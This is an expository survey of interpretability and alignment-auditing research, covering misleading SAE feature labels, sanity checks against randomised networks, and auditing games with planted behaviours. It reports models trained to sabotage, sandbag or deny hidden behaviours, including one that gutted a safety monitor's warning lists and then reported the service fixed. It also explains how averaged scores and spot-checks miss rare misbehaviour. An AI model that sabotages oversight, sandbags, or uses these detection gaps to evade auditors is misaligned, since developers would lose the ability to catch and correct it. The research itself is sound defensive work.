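Dissanayake and colleagues never put a conspicuous mistake and a hidden one in the same task, so they did not test whether the first draws attention away from the second, as fights drew attention away from scouting. A reader who finds a long series of error messages in a transcript will plausibly study those and skim the inconspicuous command that changed a file's permissions. Researchers could test this by adding harmless errors to some copies of a transcript and comparing how often readers of each version find the command.

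Readers of long transcripts also have to choose between ignoring events and going back. Interviews with 17 developers, which *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises, describe oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb instead of full review. How well spot-checking works depends on how often the behaviour occurs. If a reader checks a random fraction $q$ of the steps and the behaviour appears in $k$ of them, the chance of seeing it at least once is approximately

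$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

A reader who checks 100 steps at random out of 2,000 has a 5 percent chance of seeing something the agent did once, and a 64 percent chance of seeing something it did 20 times. Real readers don't choose steps at random, and if they go to the error messages first, their chance of seeing a single action that produced no error could be lower than 5 percent.

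## What do the tools hide, and what do they show that is not there?

A feature dashboard's software selects which examples to show, and the user may never find out what it left out, whereas someone who spot-checks an agent's transcript decides which steps to read.

A wrong conclusion drawn from such a display can come from the method, the display or the reader. The method is at fault if its results don't correspond to anything the model learned. The display is at fault if it selects or describes sound results in a misleading way. The reader is at fault if the necessary information was on the screen and they overlooked or misinterpreted it. Improving the display won't fix a faulty method, and training readers won't fix a faulty method or a misleading display.

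### Twenty examples out of ten thousand

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a collection of texts. Of these tokens, 500 are about tax law, including the 200 that activate the feature most strongly. A dashboard of the 20 strongest examples will show only tax law, although tax law makes up only 5 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. A random sample of 20 active tokens would include one about tax law on average, and 36 percent of such samples would include none.

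Whether "tax law" is a bad label depends on its use. If the 200 strongest activations are 50 times as strong as the rest, tax law accounts for about half of the feature's total activity. The label might then be a fair guide to cases where the feature strongly affects the output. But it would mislead an auditor who wants to know why the feature was weakly active on a misfiled repair request.

Automatic scoring can have the same bias. One common test mixes a feature's strongest examples with random texts and checks how well the label separates them. "Tax law" would pass almost perfectly, because it fits all the strong examples and hardly any of the random texts. The test would rarely include any of the other 9,500 tokens. A test that uses only the strong examples is even easier to pass, since even the label "text" would fit them all. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 18 scoring metrics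 through two sanity checks and advises against relying on either kind of test alone.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on SAEs for language models, checks for this risk with a control that scores labels only on randomly selected fragments. It concludes that the high scores did not come from using top examples. But the control compares averages over many features, so individual features could still resemble the one for tax law.

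### One neuron, three meanings

The strongest examples also depend on which texts the researchers searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the language model BERT 624,712 sentences from four datasets: one of questions from the website Quora, two from Wikipedia and one from online novels. They then looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most strongly activated a given neuron, a single number in the model's activations.

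In the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the software had selected each set. Two annotators judged every set.

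| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for one neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 | 3 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 | 0 |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 | 14 |

A random direction is an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer, so there is no reason to expect it to represent a concept. Yet the sentences that activated random directions most strongly looked as meaningful as those for single neurons. This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be near each other and have something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, so the pattern changes with the dataset. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

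The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. That part of the illusion was their error, but more careful annotators would still have seen real patterns that held only within one dataset.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that some directions have a stable meaning. They checked whether individual words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, this held for about a quarter of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9 percent of pairs passed in all four datasets, but almost none would have passed by chance. SAE features should be less prone to this illusion than single neurons, but searching a second dataset is still an easy way to check for it.

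### Labels that fit only their own examples

Recent studies test automatic labels on more than the examples shown on the dashboard. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines features whose labels describe the content of a text. If such a label is right, the feature should stay active when the same content appears in different words or another language.

| Version of the sentence | Features inactive at layer 16 | Features inactive at layer 53 |
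|---|---|---|
| Reworded in English | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Serbian, average of two alphabets | 21.0% | 30.1% |

Some features were active on a sentence written in one Serbian alphabet but not on the same sentence written in the other. In a manually checked sample of these features, the labels mostly fit the strongest examples, so a reader who compared the label with the dashboard would have seen nothing wrong.

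A feature can fail to activate on reworded text even if its label describes the concept well. Many SAEs allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes how, after a rewording, other features may score slightly higher and push the original one below the cutoff. Another cause is feature absorption, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* illustrates with a feature for "math" that stays inactive when a more specific feature for "algebra" is active. Training encourages absorption because it rewards the SAE for using few features. Both problems come from the method, so a more precise label could warn users about them but wouldn't fix them.

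In other cases, the label leaves out something important. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature that a language model had labelled as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The paper's system of AI agents tests a label by writing 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises the label. The system found that this feature responds mainly to informal French.

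Revised labels ranked first for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on which language model wrote them. But each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones. With four, a revised label would rank first 80 percent of the time even if all five were equally good. The French example is therefore better evidence that testing can correct a label.

Wrong labels also cause problems for researchers who use them as ground truth. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes a human review of 100 feature descriptions that scored zero for not matching the automatic label. The reviewers attributed 43.5 percent of the failures to poor labels and only 27 percent to genuine mistakes by the model that wrote the descriptions. Another 18 percent involved features active too rarely to describe well, and 11 percent were mistakes by the AI judge. The sample contained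 only failures, so the percentages don't measure how common poor labels are overall.

Researchers have no agreed way to produce or score labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, note that researchers still disagree about how to sample strong and weak examples. Such choices matter a great deal, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to how the labelling process is set up.

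### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

A method may also produce convincing explanations that have little to do with what the model learned. Researchers can test for this by replacing the model's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it learned, and running the method again. If the new explanations look as good as the old ones, then looking good is not evidence that an explanation reflects what the model learned.

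In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), they showed that the maps could still look plausible after the network's weights were randomised. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks sensible to anyone who can see the bird, whatever the network is doing. Researchers could discover the problem by comparing the map with one from the randomised network, but not by studying a single map more carefully.

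Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on several randomised versions of those models. In a further control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the model received a different input each time the same word appeared. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated that feature.

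In many settings, the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones, particularly among the larger models. The control scored close to chance, which helps explain the result. A network with random weights still receives the same vector whenever the word "trainers" appears in its input, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Features that respond to a single word are easy to label and predict.

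The researchers also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but still responded to only one or a few in the randomised models. The trained models had therefore learned something more abstract, but the label scores did not reflect it.

In one example, a feature from a fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its automatic label, which describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, is mistaken. A careful reader of the examples could notice the simpler explanation, that the feature responds to "Stark", but a user who reads only the label can't.

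Defenders of SAEs mostly accepted the results and blamed the scoring method. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that single-token features had inflated the scores. Commenters also pointed out that Anthropic had tried a random one-layer model in 2023. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. But if the defenders are right, a feature's high label score is weak evidence that it represents anything more than a single token.

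In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but fixed some parts of the SAE at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, on a test where guessing scores 0.5. They also did about as well at changing one fact in the model's output without affecting others, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

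The closest matches came from a version that was only partly random. Its feature directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. One model's activations had 2,304 dimensions. Random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, but a direction with this much freedom can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with nearly any target, so the SAE had plenty of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs, which seems right.

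### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance some appeared to respond.

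The paper argues that interpretability researchers should test their findings against a null baseline, meaning a system that lacks the mechanism they claim to have found. They would apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the model and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained model, $T_b$ is the score on randomised copy $b$, and the numerator is the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model. A small $\hat{p}$ means that random networks rarely score that well. With 20 copies, the lowest possible $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

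The paper tests this idea on probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer had a statistically significant advantage over 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes can work on randomised copies because traces of a word like "terrible" can survive random layers, and a review that contains that word is probably negative.

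Some results from trained models do beat the randomised baseline. BERT's middle layers were better than the randomised copies at identifying parts of speech. In a small Pythia model, probes could partly predict a place's location from the vectors for its name, before the model had processed them. Even so, the trained model's last layers did clearly better than random ones.

Beating a random network shows that training made a difference, but not that the model uses the information. Failing to beat one doesn't prove that the information is absent. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

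Peng and colleagues make a similar distinction in defence of SAEs. They accept that simpler methods are better at detecting a concept someone has already chosen, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. But SAEs can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for. Even for known concepts, some poor results may occur because researchers selected or labelled features badly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that when researchers do both properly, SAEs can match LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs little compute, at steering a model's output. A false lead is a serious problem for an auditor only if they report it without testing it.

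### What the features leave out

An SAE also produces an incomplete account of the activations. Researchers usually measure how complete it is by explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is the original activation and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average activation. One SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained in the usual way scored 0.85. The other 15 percent of the variance is in an error term that no feature describes, so it has no dashboard or label.

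A high score can also hide how many features an SAE misses. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and others very rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

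An SAE can easily miss rare features because they hardly affect its average error. It can ignore a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 and still reconstruct almost everything accurately. This is a serious weakness for auditing, since the behaviour an auditor is looking for may occur only in unusual circumstances. The exact percentages measured with artificial features may not carry over to language models, because those features were independent of each other and pointed in random directions.

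A model may still represent a concept even if an auditor finds no feature that matches it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. It is also difficult to choose a better SAE from published scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of quality metrics and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. The others were noisier than the field had assumed.

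Attribution graphs have the same gaps because researchers build them from similar features, and pruning creates more. The error nodes show that part of the explanation is missing, but not what that part is.

Readers can't tell from a published graph how many others the researchers failed to understand. To report a fair success rate, researchers would have to choose the prompts in advance, report every attempt and say what counts as a satisfying explanation. Even then, the rate could count wrong explanations as successes, because it would measure only how often the researchers were satisfied.

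### Several explanations that fit equally well

Sometimes the evidence fits more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The network outputs 1 if either node is 1, so its output always equals its input.

A common way to test which nodes make up a mechanism is to set every node outside the proposed mechanism to 0 and see whether the output stays the same. If nodes A and B can each produce the output on their own, then A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. Removing one node at a time never changes the output, so it may seem that neither node matters.

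A discriminating test keeps the input at 0 and forces one of the nodes to 1.

| Test | Actual output | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "A and B" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only "A and B" is right both times. The test was easy to design because we already knew the network had two paths. In a large model, backup paths may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which intervention would reveal them.

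Lin and Liu argue that papers often report the result of an intervention without stating what else must be true for that result to support the proposed mechanism. The table gives their four examples in simplified form.

| Method | Typical result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copying in an activation changes the output | Whether the effect follows a path the model normally uses |
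| Steering with an SAE feature | Strengthening the feature changes behaviour | Whether the feature is a basic unit of the model or one of many possible ways to divide its activations |
| Causal abstraction, which matches activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm | The match scores highly | Whether the software found a real correspondence or a coincidental one |
| Probing with ablation, which removes information a probe has found | Behaviour stays the same | Whether the model also holds the information elsewhere |

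Patching can mislead because the copied activation may change the output exactly as the researcher predicted, but do so by switching on a path that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu credit Makelov and colleagues with demonstrating this problem.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers to see whether researchers state such assumptions. None had a section on these assumptions, and eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score instead. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and only one person coded them, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is.

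They then had two people code 30 papers, mostly from their abstracts. Depending on how they resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 papers substituted a validation score for stated assumptions. The coders found no dedicated sections on assumptions, but they could easily have missed one when they read only the abstract. They often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The logical point in the table doesn't depend on these counts.

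One objection is that interpretability is closer to engineering than to causal science. If strengthening a feature reliably stops an unwanted behaviour, a developer may not care whether the feature is a basic unit. That is reasonable as long as the developer claims only that the intervention works in the cases tested, but predicting what will happen in new cases requires knowing which explanation is right.

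### Which faults can a reader see?

A careful reader could catch some of these faults on the screen, while others need a new experiment.

| Fault | Main source | Visible on the screen? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label contradicts the examples | Display | Yes, if the examples are there | Read the examples before the label |
| The strongest examples are unrepresentative | Display | Only if the page also shows weaker ones | Sample all activations and search other datasets |
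| The label leaves out a condition, such as French | Display | Sometimes, if every example shares it | Change one property of the text at a time |
| A feature misses cases that fit its label | Method | No | Test rewordings and narrower topics |
| The explanation would look as good for a random network | Method | No | Repeat the analysis on randomised models |
| The SAE has no feature for a concept | Method | No, though some tools show the total error | Try another SAE or search the activations directly |
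| A rival explanation fits equally well | Method | Rarely | Find an intervention for which the two predict different results |

Whether a misreading is the user's fault or the tool's can depend on what the tool shows. A user who sees all three "Stark" examples and still accepts the label is at fault, but if the tool shows only the label, the fault is in the display. A user who treats the strongest examples as typical is more to blame if the tool shows how it selected them and lets the user open weaker ones.

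Even experts find these faults hard to sort. In *DECODE* (2026), experts assigned SAE features to five diagnostic categories and found SAE-caused failures that an automatic baseline had classified as valid. But the labels that three experts each assigned by hand scored only 0.60 to 0.65 against the reference answers, where 1 is perfect. The study deliberately selected ambiguous features, so experts would probably do better on typical ones. When software extended each expert's judgements to other features, the scores fell to between 0.23 and 0.29.

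## How do auditors fare when a behaviour has been planted?

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. Some games also include harmless models, so auditors can't win by suspecting every model and organisers can count false alarms as well as misses.

### One person, one agent and 2,100 transcripts

Anthropic audits new versions of its Claude models before releasing them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lighter version of this audit would catch a model openly working against the company. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones.

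Petri, an automated auditing agent, first put each model into invented situations and recorded what it did. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 written instructions. Petri then summarised each transcript, scored it for signs such as misaligned or bizarre behaviour, and combined the results into average scores and a report on each model. Sam Bowman, one of the researchers, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models. Reading every transcript would have left him at most 3.4 seconds for each, so he went through the ones with the highest scores.

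The auditor classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of more than 97 percent of being a saboteur and each harmless model less than 50 percent. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. The result comes from a single expert, and the saboteurs were fairly easy to detect. For example, in a Petri test that involved repairing a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was working again.

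Without the human, the audit would have caught only that model. Its sabotage was clear in both the overall report and the average scores. The other two saboteurs did not stand out in either, even though the summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged their sabotage correctly. That evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of transcripts.

An invented example shows how averages can lose it. Suppose ten of a model's 2,100 transcripts score 8 points above the rest. They raise the mean by only

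$$\frac{10 \times 8}{2100} \approx 0.04$$

If scores normally vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the two models' averages has a standard error of about 0.06, so nobody could distinguish this increase from chance. The model would need more than 30 such transcripts before its average differed detectably. A person who sorts the transcripts by score sees the ten immediately, but someone who reads 50 at random has a 21 percent chance of seeing at least one.

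Saboteurs were harder to tell apart from harmless models in the real audit, because the harmless models also misbehaved erratically. One harmless model gave a false report while acting as a monitor. The auditor took this as a warning sign but could not confirm any other clear case of sabotage by that model, so it kept the probability that the model was a saboteur below 50 percent. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if it had compared them with the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less.

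Average scores can also change when the model under audit stays the same. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for coding agents that cheat on impossible tasks. When they gave the auditing agent records of the model's behaviour on a related test, the average cheating score rose in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. Most of the increase remained when they supplied only the abstract of the paper describing the test. Two averages are therefore comparable only if the auditing agent had the same material in both audits.

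### A game the auditors lost

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder game with their partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four auditors had to find which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Two of the models were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The auditors also had a small model they knew was harmless, for comparison.

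The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase and up to 80 on the second, when they could also retrain the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | The truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
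| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |

The auditors judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They probably exaggerated some of the probabilities they gave that a model was sandbagging, because to win, they had to give at least 90 percent for every sandbagger and at most 50 percent for every harmless model. But they also wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

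The most instructive false alarm was Yew, a copy of the small comparison model padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors expected the models under investigation to be more capable than the comparison model, so they became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. They observed its behaviour correctly but explained it wrongly because of that expectation.

An AI agent that helped them analyse transcripts made a similar mistake about Baobab. It noted that Baobab had scored 49.9 percent on a science test and suggested that the model might be aiming for a result that looked neither weak nor strong. The agent could just as easily have read a much lower score as a sign of hidden ability, so its hypothesis ruled out very little.

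The auditors relied most on prompting. They tried many instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising jumps in a model's scores. Harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did. The auditors tested so many combinations of prompt, model and task that they could not repeat each one often enough to be confident in the result. Some jumps would have happened by chance, which was also the problem with the dead salmon scan.

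The best evidence in the first phase came from probes trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. Their scores were high for Cedar on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also responded to double negatives, and the auditors weren't sure what the probes had learned to detect, so they gave the scores little weight. The probes were right about Cedar, so the auditors were too cautious, whereas many of the data scientists who used SHAP accepted a display they did not understand. Caution helped the auditors with Oak. When they told Oak to underperform, its probe scores did not rise as they should have, so the auditors disregarded them.

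In the second phase, the auditors trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether their scores on that test improved. Cedar's improved so much that the auditors changed their minds about it. They ran out of time before doing this for Yew or for the hacking challenges. They did train Oak on two other kinds of task and saw no improvement on the challenges, which apparently led them to classify it as harmless. But a model that sandbags on a single task could also give that result. Tests after the game showed that training on a hacking challenge would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

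According to the summary in the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, reading transcripts and prompting were largely ineffective, and probes were promising but easily confused. Training on one correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. The training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

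Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only after the game, when they already knew the answers. In the sandbagging models, they found features for hedging, refusals and programming errors among the most active ones. But they had built both sandbaggers from an ordinary Llama model, and its most active feature on the tests was labelled as explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. An auditor who hadn't checked the ordinary model could easily have taken such a feature as evidence of sandbagging. The researchers remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped during the game.

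### More than 11,000 audits by an agent

Games with human auditors are slow to run, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an investigator agent instead. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

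The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an additional tool. At the end of each run, it narrowed its hypotheses to at most ten guesses. Another language model counted the run as a success if any guess captured the planted behaviour. With 16 runs for each model and configuration, this comes to 11,648 audits.

The scoring is lenient, since a list can contain nine wrong guesses and still count as a success, and the agent doesn't have to choose among its guesses. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

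In March 2026, the researchers reported a success rate of about 37 percent with chat alone and over 50 percent with the best prompting tools. They also found that some of the models had been trained on faulty data, and the paper gives results from a rerun with corrected versions.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
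| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say, and in prefilling, it has to begin its answer with words the agent has chosen. In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the tool returns all the results at once. When the agent used these techniques without batches, it did no better than with chat alone.

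SAEs and the logit lens added little for any type of model. How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered more. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Tools that read or alter the model's internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest type, but barely changed or slightly reduced it on the others.

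SAEs did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the labels of its most active features. These included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", so the agent began asking about AI policy and noticed that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

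In terms of information foraging theory, the labels had a strong scent and led the agent to the right patch. But they mostly gave the topic, and the agent still had to talk to the model to discover its attitude. Other tools were more reliable. Batch prefilling and batch text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded in 14.

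### Why good evidence did not become right answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without the agent. In one test, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well in such tests but did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap may arise because the judge knows what to look for. A judge who knows that the answer is AI regulation will recognise "regulatory frameworks" as a clue, while the agent has to pick it out of a long list. The researchers offer three further explanations.

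Agents underused good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill an answer, they often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway, which is as uninformative as asking a suspected extrovert how to liven up a party. People neglect tools too, as most of the StarCraft students did with the production list. The Institute's auditors also set aside a useful tool, but they had seen the probes respond to double negatives, whereas agents that never tried a tool had no chance to find it unreliable.

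Agents also followed false leads. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only agents almost never raised. The summaries helped agents identify models that deferred to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17) but made them worse at identifying models with strong views on animal welfare (37 of 64, compared with 60). Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and agents spent time investigating these.

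Humans had similar trouble when the fights distracted the StarCraft students and the odd habits misled the Institute's auditors. However, a wrong suggestion doesn't always do harm. In Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, pairs of hypotheses helped developers even though one in each pair was wrong, but the developers could check both by running a short program. An agent with 50 summaries has many more leads to follow and no single test to settle each one.

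Finally, agents saw evidence of the behaviour without recognising it. One model wrote programs that contained the expected answers to test cases instead of solving the problem. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. The data scientist who decided that the spike at age 38 made sense made the same kind of mistake.

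In another experiment with agents, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, 2026) gave seven language models simulated networks of 20 genes, each with one hidden fault. The models could alter genes, observe the effects, name the fault and then propose a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55 percent of them, because changing another gene can compensate for a fault. In Huang and colleagues' terms, many of these repairs were valid but not correct.

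The researchers could use the simulation to identify which experiments would separate the true fault from its rivals. Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one in 91 percent of sessions, yet they diagnosed only 30 percent of those sessions correctly. The researchers then gave the models complete records of earlier investigations. When the models were also given two possible causes and what each predicted for every experiment, they chose the right cause 88 to 100 percent of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy dropped to between 51 and 74 percent. The models could find and interpret a discriminating result, but they had trouble working out what each hypothesis implied. An auditor reading a list of SAE labels must also work out which labels would appear if the model had one planted behaviour rather than another.

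### Why an agent's mistakes are not evidence about people

An agent and a person can make the same mistake for different reasons. A person may neglect a tool because it is tedious or has misled them before, while an agent's habits come from its training and instructions. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that an earlier investigator agent fixated on early hypotheses, as developers do, but also lost track of where it was in a long investigation, which they did not consider a human failing. They warn that such differences limit what anyone can conclude about which tools would help human auditors.

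The researchers had tested the agent on a game that people had already played. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and *AuditBench* reports that three of them detected it. The agent succeeded in 13 percent of its runs, or 42 percent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Four teams are too few for a precise comparison, and a team of people differs from a single run of an agent in more than how it reasons.

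The best tool for an agent may be a poor one for a person. A large batch in AuditBench returns 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each, or up to roughly 9,600 words in total. An agent can take that in at once, but a person reading 240 words a minute would need up to 40 minutes. People might do better with a short ranked list, even though a long unranked one gives an agent more information. Researchers would have to give human auditors the same tools and models to find out.

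Repeated runs don't fully solve the problem of small samples either. Sixteen runs of one agent give a good estimate of how that agent performs, but the agent has the same habits in every run, whereas 16 people would have different habits.

### Are planted behaviours like real ones?

Results from these games also depend on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each family, they used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Interpretability tools still revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. No training method consistently made the quirk easiest to detect across quirks and tools, but it was often among the hardest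 to detect in models that acquired it as part of their ordinary training. Behaviours that arise by accident may be more like the quirks in those models.

Some planted behaviours may be too weak to serve as ground truth. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3 14B, which is smaller than the Llama model used for the main results. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Seven passed. If an auditor found nothing in one of the other six, that might be because the planted behaviour was weak. This objection applies less to the main results, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model.

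Tool rankings can also change when a tool is redesigned. The poor result for honesty steering in the table above reflects one version of the tool. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a redesigned version found the planted behaviour in about 83 to 91 percent of runs on part of AuditBench, compared with about 35 to 39 percent for the original on the same models.

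It is harder to tell whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, when asked to explain a short program, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After an investigator agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model.

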